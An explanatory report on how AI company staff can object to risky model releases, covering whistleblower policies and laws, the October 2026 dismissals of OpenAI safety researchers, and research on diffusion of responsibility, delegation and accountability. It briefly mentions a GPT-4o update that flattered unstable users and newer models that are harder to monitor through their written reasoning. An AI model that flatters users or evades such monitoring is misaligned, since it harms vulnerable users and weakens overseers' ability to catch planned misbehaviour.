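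OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it involved good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is true, and a company couldn't function if everyone who lost an argument filed a complaint, but a reviewer who was right about Kestrel would get the same answer as one who was wrong. AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive any leading AI company had published, but found no way to appeal an outcome or take a concern directly to the board's committee.

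The protection from retaliation has a similar limit. OpenAI forbids punishing people who raise concerns in good faith, including by isolating them or reducing their responsibilities. It also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but that second protection doesn't cover an engineer who won't certify his filter for a launch that breaks no rule. He could argue that his refusal was a way of raising a concern, but the policy doesn't clearly protect his job if his manager treats the refusal as poor performance.

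A Future of Life Institute survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), listed framework violations separately from credible safety concerns that involve no policy violation. This distinction is useful for judging any reporting system, because companies can investigate an alleged breach by comparing what people did with what the rules required. An employee who objects to a release that followed the rules is asking senior people to reconsider their own judgment, and often to lose money by doing so.

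### The risk of reporting inside the company

AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to show why employees should be careful. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported their concern inside the company, but people who did so accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both percentages described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who did not, since (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) is about 6.3.

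The figures don't describe the same group, so the real ratio could be quite different. Companies also, unsurprisingly, retaliate mainly against people they know have complained. Still, the figures give some support to AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. Seeing a lawyer first could delay an objection to a release, which is most useful before launch, and launch may be only days away.

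### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks, also protects "covered employees," staff whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

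An evaluator who tests models for biological weapons risks is clearly covered. A product manager or payments engineer probably isn't, although either might be the first to learn that the company has dropped a safeguard. AIWI noticed that OpenAI lets all its staff use its anonymous channel, which may mean that the company considers everyone covered, though a court could disagree.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, whatever their job. Breaking a published framework is now such a violation, so employees outside the safety teams are protected if they report a breach. They have no similar protection if they object to a lawful release, and even a covered employee's concern must involve a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the threshold is more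 than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An update that made ChatGPT flatter unstable users would probably not meet it.

A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because they rarely have proof of what their managers were thinking.

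The European Union's AI Act extends a 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects a wide group, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive also protects people who go to the press if an earlier report produced no proper action in time, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or if going to the authorities would expose them to retaliation or lead someone to destroy evidence. SB 53 has no comparable protection for going to the press.

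European protection still depends on a suspected breach of European law. But the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks, so an employee could reasonably suspect that a dangerous release broke the Act even though the company's framework allowed it. She would be in a stronger position than a colleague in most American states, who would have to find a specific law that the company had broken. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception.

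The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover current and former employees and contractors in any role, who could report to a supervisor, a regulator or a member of Congress. Anyone who proved retaliation would get their job back and double their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

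For decades, federal employees have had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic. (Koch also leads AIWI, so the two sources are not independent.) An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the developer's response to a danger was inadequate, though the developer might argue that following its framework was an appropriate response.

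| What the employee reports | Anthropic's breach policy | OpenAI's policy | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of the framework | Covered | Covered | Covered, for staff who work on safety risks | Covered if it breaks federal law or leaves a substantial and specific danger without a proper response |
| A catastrophic danger from a release that broke no rule | Outside its scope | Covered, without a formal investigation | Covered, for the same staff | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific |
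| A smaller danger from a release that broke no rule | Outside its scope | Covered, without a formal investigation | Not covered | Possibly covered |

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June he had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced.

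Another proposal, a package in the House of Representatives, could change the state protections by putting the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Whether staff would gain or lose protection would depend on the whistleblower provisions that came with it.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

The present rules are partly a response to a dispute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that April after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the company began removing the harsher terms from its agreements and created an anonymous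 hotline.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was of little use to them because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. According to TechRepublic, they asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to report risks, support open criticism and end retaliation. OpenAI published its first reporting policy that October.

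Better policies have not ended disputes about why people lose their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

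### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice any plans to misbehave. Wang had helped promote a letter calling for slower AI development.

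OpenAI first told the *Wall Street Journal* that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, after the researchers had made their case in public, OpenAI responded with a longer statement, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. The company said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the information was or what the researchers had done with it.

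The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said he was given no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

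In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it. They sent the letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

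Neither account is proven. OpenAI may have good legal and personal reasons to keep the details of an investigation private, and permission to talk to METR wouldn't have covered sharing everything. But without those details, outsiders can't tell how serious the violation was. The researchers know what they shared, but their claim about OpenAI's motive is an inference. The timing supports it, since all three worked on subjects that had recently embarrassed the company. But OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from them. The blogger Zvi, who is sceptical of the company, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

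Both accounts could also be partly true. The three researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if other people had broken it. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had mishandled similar information, which a court could examine. Under SB 53, the researchers would first have to show that their warnings met the law's conditions, but they would not have to show that the warnings were the only reason for the dismissals.

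Staff contacts with METR would be harder to protect. SB 53 covers reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. The federal bill is similar. OpenAI's own policy lets staff report to an "outside authority" without telling the company, but its examples are all government bodies, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. So an OpenAI employee who shares evidence with METR depends on the company's permission, even if METR is the organisation most likely to understand the evidence.

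Representative Greg Casar, who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the details since. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for an alleged leak. He at least claimed to know which act the company had objected to, though according to Zvi, he considers that reason a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board.

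The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever account is correct, because an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid doing it. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying it is forgiving of "good-faith mistakes". That assurance would be more convincing if staff could compare such mistakes with what the three did.

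This uncertainty affects how much blame staff deserve for not reporting a concern. Someone at OpenAI who now notices a fault in a test can still tell the Safety Advisory Group, and the policy protects her if she does, so it would be hard to excuse her for telling nobody. But if the group dismissed her concern, it would be hard to blame her for not taking it to METR.

### Objecting together

It is harder for a company to punish a thousand objecting employees than three. Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, to "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, which she described as a request to the American government. She guessed that they were about 8–10% of everyone who works at AI companies.

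A letter like this lets people object without having to prove that their own company broke a rule. A worried employee can also learn from it how many colleagues share her concern. By Wang's estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign, but some of them may have agreed with the letter and been afraid to sign, or may never have seen it.

Employees have sometimes had far more power when they acted together. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the directors resign. He was back within days. The letter succeeded because almost everyone signed and the company could not have operated without them. But it also reversed a decision by the board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive, so staff who act together do not necessarily make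 a company more cautious.

None of these letters asked a company to withhold a particular model. Such a letter would be much harder to organize because the evidence about an unreleased model is usually confidential, and an employee who showed it to colleagues while collecting signatures might violate the rules on sensitive information. There may also be very little time. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week, barely long enough for evaluators to agree on their findings. A joint memo from the few people who ran the tests is more realistic than a petition, and the decision-maker would find it harder to dismiss as one person's excessive caution.

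### What staff can tell the outside assessors

OpenAI's outside assessors could give staff another way to be heard, but the November terms restrict whom the assessors can talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, assessors from Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

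None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks that only two of them are allowed to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors have missed.

The terms that Zvi quotes also limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo cannot use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This is a sensible safeguard against publishing gossip as fact, but if OpenAI alone could verify an employee's warning, the public might learn only that Apollo had information it could not use.

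OpenAI replied that nobody has yet established standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. They can examine training data and test results directly, so they don't depend entirely on what staff tell them.

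The three dismissed researchers were not satisfied. Korbak accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

The restrictions have a reasonable purpose, since anyone with free access to staff and Slack could learn trade secrets or details that would help someone steal a model. But they make the assessors a poor choice for an employee who wants to object confidentially. If one of Kestrel's reviewers, who is not on the approved list, wanted to tell Apollo that the head of products ignored the group's advice, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it with him. Zvi also notes that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether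 OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so Apollo might have to treat the complaint as outside its remit. The reviewer could keep his name from the company by using OpenAI's anonymous line, which its compliance team manages, or by going to the California attorney general.

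## Whether shared procedures weaken judgment and named accountability restores it

Kestrel's reviewer will look for a way to report his concern only if he feels partly responsible for the release. A procedure that divides the decision among many people might weaken that sense of responsibility, because he can assume that someone else will deal with the problem. If so, naming one person who must answer for the release might help. Researchers have tested both ideas, but almost never on people who release AI models.

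### Deciding in a group

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) asked 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, either to take €10 and let the experimenters gas a healthy mouse or to take nothing and save it. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money.

Other participants decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake and no chance to talk. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6% took it, and no group saved its mice. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died anyway, so the experiment saved many of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

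The reward was the same in both versions, but the chance that refusing it would save any mice was different, and the participants who thought this chance was smallest were the most likely to take the money. The gap between the two versions could fairly easily have been luck (p = 0.04), but Falk and colleagues found it again when they replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. In that experiment, 39.7% of people kept the money when they decided alone and 58.3% did in groups (p = 0.004). When the groups played a second time, their share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while people who decided alone behaved much as before.

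In another version, people chose in turn and could see what earlier members of their group had done. Once somebody had destroyed the group's donation, nearly everyone who followed took the money too. The people who went first started out about as generous as those who decided alone, but by the second round, when most of them had seen their sacrifice achieve nothing, 77% took the money.

This is good evidence that "it would have happened anyway" changes what people do, and isn't just something they say afterwards. It applies most directly to an employee who thinks a launch will go ahead whatever she does. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might think so, since the company's leaders can overrule the group.

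A release that needs several approvals is different, because one refusal can stop it. The temptation, which the experiment did not test, is to approve a doubtful model in the hope that a colleague will catch the problem. Colleagues can also talk to each other, and two reviewers who agree to object together have more influence than two strangers at separate computers.

The participants greatly overestimated their influence. In the first round of the donation experiment, the chance that all seven other members of a group would give up the money was about 0.2%, but most people thought it was far higher. A company therefore couldn't expect better behaviour just from telling its staff how much their objections actually count, and would have to make those objections count for more. Even so, about 18% of those certain that their refusal would save no mice refused anyway.

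### Handing the decision to someone else

A chief executive who delegates a release decision may also be passing on the blame for it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame shifts when a decision is delegated. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and had one of them, the decider, choose between two ways of dividing 20 points. Under the fair division, everyone got 5. Under the unfair one, the decider and a second player, the potential delegate, got 9 each, and the other two players got 1 each. The decider could also hand the choice to the delegate. One of the two players who stood to lose could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

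Deciders who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, they lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. Total punishment was about 5 points either way, so delegating shifted most of people's anger to the delegate but did almost nothing to reduce it.

The deciders seem to have understood this, since only 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, although only about 40% of the delegates chose the unfair division. In a ten-round version, the deciders learned to delegate more often, but the punishing players never learned to blame them more.

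In one variation, the decider could get the unfair division only by delegating. Delegating therefore meant giving up a guaranteed fair result, yet deciders who did so lost 1.53 points, only slightly more than before, and the difference could easily be chance. Leaving the choice to a die shifted less of the blame. A decider who did this, with a 40% chance of the unfair result, lost 2.98 points when that result came up.

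A later experiment, *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, found that people could escape blame even when they delegated to intermediaries who had no power. This result gives some support to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones.

These results suggest a problem with OpenAI's rule that the chief executive may choose a delegate. If Kestrel went wrong, the public would probably be angrier with the head of products than with the person who gave her the decision. But the experiments measured whom people punish, and people can punish the wrong person. The participants were also students who met once, with small sums at stake, and knew nothing about each other's past behaviour. A board that has watched a chief executive delegate every awkward decision for three years might judge him more harshly.

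### Acting under orders

Delegation can also change how responsible people feel for the decisions they carry out. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which pairs of female students took turns harming each other. One key earned a student five pence by taking money from her partner or, in other pairs, by giving her partner a painful electric shock. Another key did no harm. Sometimes the student chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

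Each press produced a tone after a short delay, and the students estimated its length. People usually experience the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they act voluntarily. The estimates are therefore an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. An indirect measure is useful because people asked directly might deny responsibility just to avoid blame.

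In the first experiment, which had 58 usable participants, their estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. In the second, which had 20, the students also rated their own responsibility, at 87% when they chose freely and 35% under orders. Their brains responded less strongly to the tone when they had obeyed.

The sense of agency fell whether or not the student had harmed anyone, so the orders seem to have caused the drop, not guilt about the harm. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* later found a similar effect in people who gave shocks but never received them.

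In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a commander to the experiment and found that commanders' sense of agency also fell when they made someone else act. The agency that people lost when following orders therefore did not simply pass to whoever gave them. In a company, an executive who tells an evaluator to sign and the evaluator who signs might each feel that the other did it.

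The samples were small, and in the 2016 study everyone made the free choices before the ordered ones, so tiredness or practice might explain part of the difference. The orders were also much more direct than anything in a safety framework. An evaluator usually decides for herself how to test a model, and nobody stands over her. The experiment is closer to a manager telling her to approve a report by five o'clock. People can also feel less responsible than they are, and Caspar and her co-authors explicitly deny that their results excuse people who "only obeyed orders".

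### Reading a code of ethics

If procedures weaken judgment, a company might try to strengthen it with written principles. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's code, members should challenge rules they judge unethical, but this advice is useful only if it affects what they do.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven short dilemmas, such as whether to copy data to a personal drive to work at home. About half of the participants saw the code first, while the others were told only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

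The study by McNamara and colleagues was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first of two options, compared with 59% of those who had not. With about fifty people in each group, the true figure for those who had seen the code could be anywhere from roughly 6 points lower to 31 points higher than for the others. The study also measured what people said they would do, and gave them only two possible actions and "unsure". Both groups had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the study compared a detailed code with a vague one. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, and several found that codes helped.

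One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to. Perhaps a memorable disaster teaches people more than a list of principles does. But students were not randomly assigned to know the story, so those who follow the news may already have been more careful.

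Unlike a code of ethics, a safety framework requires particular tests and approvals, so it can change a release without changing anyone's views. But the study gives a company little reason to expect that an instruction in the framework's introduction will improve its engineers' judgment.

### The Challenger launch

Organisations can take years to get used to a danger, which is too slow for an hour-long experiment to capture. The best-known study of how this happens is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan went through the enormous official record expecting to find misconduct, but concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules. The usual explanation had been that they knowingly ignored the rules under pressure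 to keep to the schedule.

The accident began in a joint of one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to contain the burning gas. From 1981, engineers sometimes found after a flight that hot gas had damaged the seals, which the design was not meant to allow. They investigated, found reasons to think a margin of safety remained, and reported the problem through the formal review before the next launch. The reviewers accepted the risk. When similar damage appeared again, it looked less alarming because they had seen it before. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

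On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the cold might stiffen the seals. NASA's managers challenged their evidence. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger and could say only that the cold was a move "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and reversed the recommendation. The engineers' charts had concentrated on flights with damaged seals. Including the flights without damage, nearly all of which had launched in warmer weather, would have made the link between cold and seal damage much clearer.

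OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2025, when experienced testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off but its metrics looked good. At both OpenAI and NASA, a procedure designed to keep out unsupported opinions also made it hard to act on an expert's well-founded unease. OpenAI has since promised to take such unease more seriously. NASA had made a similar promise, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from falling foam, another fault it had come to accept over many flights. The official investigation found that NASA had repeated its earlier pattern.

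AI developers may be vulnerable to the same drift, which the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. If reviewers let each new model be 5% riskier than its predecessor, the risk would grow by about 63% over ten releases (1.05^10). A limit written in advance would stop this only if nobody redefined it.

Vaughan studied only one disaster, though, so her work doesn't show how many organisations accept growing risks without a disaster. Other accounts of the accident give more weight to schedule pressure and the managers' own choices. Thiokol's engineers could also take apart the recovered boosters and inspect the damage, an advantage that AI evaluators often lack.

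### How AI practitioners assign responsibility

People who build AI systems may also assume that responsibility lies elsewhere. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed eleven people who develop, market or sell AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The half-hour interviews covered three hypothetical problems with business software, each of which got harder as it unfolded. In one, a scheduling agent gave more work to men, younger people and those without children. It had passed every required review, and the affected workers then complained to the press.

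The study was meant to identify which moral values the interviewees would favour, but most of them seldom mentioned any. Many reasoned from the law, company policy or the demands of their job. Some placed the responsibility on customers. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Others wanted better technical safeguards and human review, and some thought a company should do more than the law required. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," a product manager said. Most people's reasoning changed little as the problems became more serious.

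A release team made up only of people like the software engineer might never ask what customers would do with the model. Roberts and Zarrin recommend that companies mix people who reason differently. This advice is plausible, but eleven interviews can't show that mixed teams make safer decisions. No second researcher checked the study's classification of the answers, and the problems were about sales tactics and work schedules, not whether to release a dangerous model.

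An earlier and larger interview study supports the same conclusion. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought that the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their responsibility or their power to address. Widder and Nafus blamed this partly on the way engineers build software from separate parts, because someone who makes a part for others to use may not know what the finished product is for.

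There are far fewer studies of the people who make release decisions at the leading developers. Researchers would need those companies' permission to observe a launch, and the companies have good reasons to refuse, since observation could hurt them commercially or embarrass them. The public letters and resignations of 2026 show that many employees feel personally responsible, but they came from the employees who felt it most strongly.

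### Judging the process or the result

If shared procedures make people feel less responsible, telling someone that she will have to justify the decision may not help. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that this kind of accountability often fails to improve judgment. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and once they have committed themselves, they look for arguments that they were right.

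Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know, before making a decision, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose opinion they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people decided than in the result. A chief executive who wants to launch within days is a very poor audience by these criteria. Outside assessors who ask for the reasoning a month later are not much better, because by then everyone involved has a decision to defend.

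Process accountability requires people to show that they gathered the evidence and weighed it properly, while outcome accountability requires them to answer for what happened. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) told business students that an investment they had chosen was doing badly and asked how much more to put into it. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided were less inclined to keep funding it than those who expected to be judged on the results. The distinction matters for release decisions because a company that gets an alarming test result after spending a year on a model faces a similar temptation to continue.

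Outcome accountability has another weakness when disasters are rare, because a careless executive, like a lax framework, can go many releases without one.

However, people held accountable for how they reach decisions can end up following procedures without much thought. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who had to answer for the accuracy of their predictions did better than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and their advantage grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both kept some of each benefit.

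The tournament suited outcome accountability because the forecasters soon found out whether they were right, whereas someone who accepts a small risk of catastrophe may never find out. But a developer could score its staff on smaller predictions, such as whether outsiders will get around a new filter within a month, and judge the release decision on the evidence and reasoning behind it. This would make it harder for an evaluator to keep writing tidy reports that turn out to be wrong.

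### Named managers in British banking

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the largest practical test of personal accountability for senior managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, politicians were frustrated that regulators could seldom hold individual bankers accountable for a bank's collapse. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

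Regulators must approve each senior manager before they start. The manager signs a statement of their responsibilities, and a bank must also keep a map showing how all the managers' responsibilities fit together. Every year, firms must certify that less senior staff whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers are fit to do it. Basic rules of conduct apply to nearly everyone else.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. They aren't automatically to blame when something goes wrong. What is reasonable depends on what the manager knew or should have known, how serious the risk was, and how much they could do about it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the plan before it took effect, so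 regulators have to prove that a manager did not.

The regime can also protect people who object. In 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. No equivalent authority could fine the head of an American AI company for that, although a court could hear a retaliation claim.

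### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The regime's closest parallel to an AI release is a computer failure. In April 2018, TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its customers' records to a new platform. *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures* (Jones, 2023) reports that the records transferred safely but the platform immediately had problems. The Independent's *Bank of England fines former TSB executive over 2018 IT meltdown* describes disruption at every branch and to internet, mobile and telephone banking. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that some customers waited more than six months for normal service and that TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

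Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was the person responsible under the regime for TSB's compliance with the rules on outsourcing, and so for supervising the platform's supplier. The supplier, another company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and was going to run it. It told TSB that it was ready, Abarca gave the board assurance, and the migration went ahead.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer in April 2023. It found that he had "failed to ensure that TSB had itself obtained sufficient assurance" from the supplier before going ahead, according to City A.M.'s *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*. It did not expect him to have built or tested the platform himself. It also found that he should not have assured the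 board in the way he did, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

A head of safety at an AI developer could easily end up in Abarca's position. Suppose her engineers tell her a filter is ready, and she tells the chief executive that the safeguards work. By TSB's standard, she should first have asked what the engineers tested and seen some of the evidence. She should also have told the chief executive which of her claims relied on what others had told her. She could have done all this in an afternoon without repeating any tests.

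The TSB case also counters one version of the defence "I followed the procedure". TSB had a project plan, a supplier that said it was ready, and a board that considered the decision. The regulator still asked whether the responsible manager had done enough to check the supplier's claim.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) set Abarca's fine at £116,600 and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he agreed to settle. According to the Bank of England, TSB had paid £48.65 million four months earlier, almost 600 times as much. A senior banker might care less about losing £81,620 than about the public finding against him.

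It is less clear that the regime prevented anything. It had applied to TSB for two years before the migration, and TSB knew exactly who was responsible for supervising the supplier, but the migration still failed. The fine came five years later. The regulator judged Abarca's process, but it probably would not have looked so closely at his assurances if the platform had worked.

No other TSB executive appears to have paid a fine, although the board had approved the migration. Abarca had a real duty and the authority to carry it out, so he was not blamed for something he had little control over. But a rule that makes one manager responsible for supervising a supplier can make it easier to stop at that manager and not ask who set the timetable.

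### Whether the regime works

Official evidence that the regime improves decisions is mostly the opinion of people who work under it. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator, and few people would tell it that personal responsibility had made no difference to them. Still, managers know things about their firms that outsiders can't see, and they had no obvious reason to praise a rule that exposed them to fines. The evaluation also didn't compare these banks with similar ones outside the regime, so it can't show whether they would have become more careful after the crisis anyway.

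Fines are not much better as evidence, because a regime that worked perfectly would produce none. Macfarlanes reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. An investigation isn't a finding of fault, and the number doesn't show how many bad decisions the regime deterred.

Better evidence that personal exposure changes behaviour comes from a study by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) of nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected part of the household's wealth, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. The study could therefore compare bankers by wedding date, which is a much better basis for comparison than their opinions of a regulation. Banks whose managers had married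 later, and so had less to lose, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and suffered larger losses in the depression of the 1870s.

Those bankers could lose their homes over losses that might well happen in their lifetimes. An AI executive who accepts a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a catastrophe can easily ignore the threat of personal punishment. So the study supports personal accountability more for ordinary failures, such as a filter that doesn't work, than for the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address.

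The British government supports the regime's central idea but thinks it costs too much. In July 2025, the Treasury and the two regulators proposed changes intended to halve the burden on firms, including requiring advance regulatory approval for fewer roles and simplifying the certification of junior staff. The proposals mainly responded to complaints about cost, and nobody had first shown which forms made banks safer, though less paperwork might give bankers more time to consider risks.

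The duty to take reasonable steps gives managers a strong reason to keep records, because a regulator may ask years later what they did. Some of these records are useful, since a weak reason is easier to notice in writing. But a manager might also request more reports than she can read, hold meetings mainly to produce minutes, and send every difficult question to a lawyer. Her file would look excellent, but preparing it would take time away from the people who could have spotted a fault.

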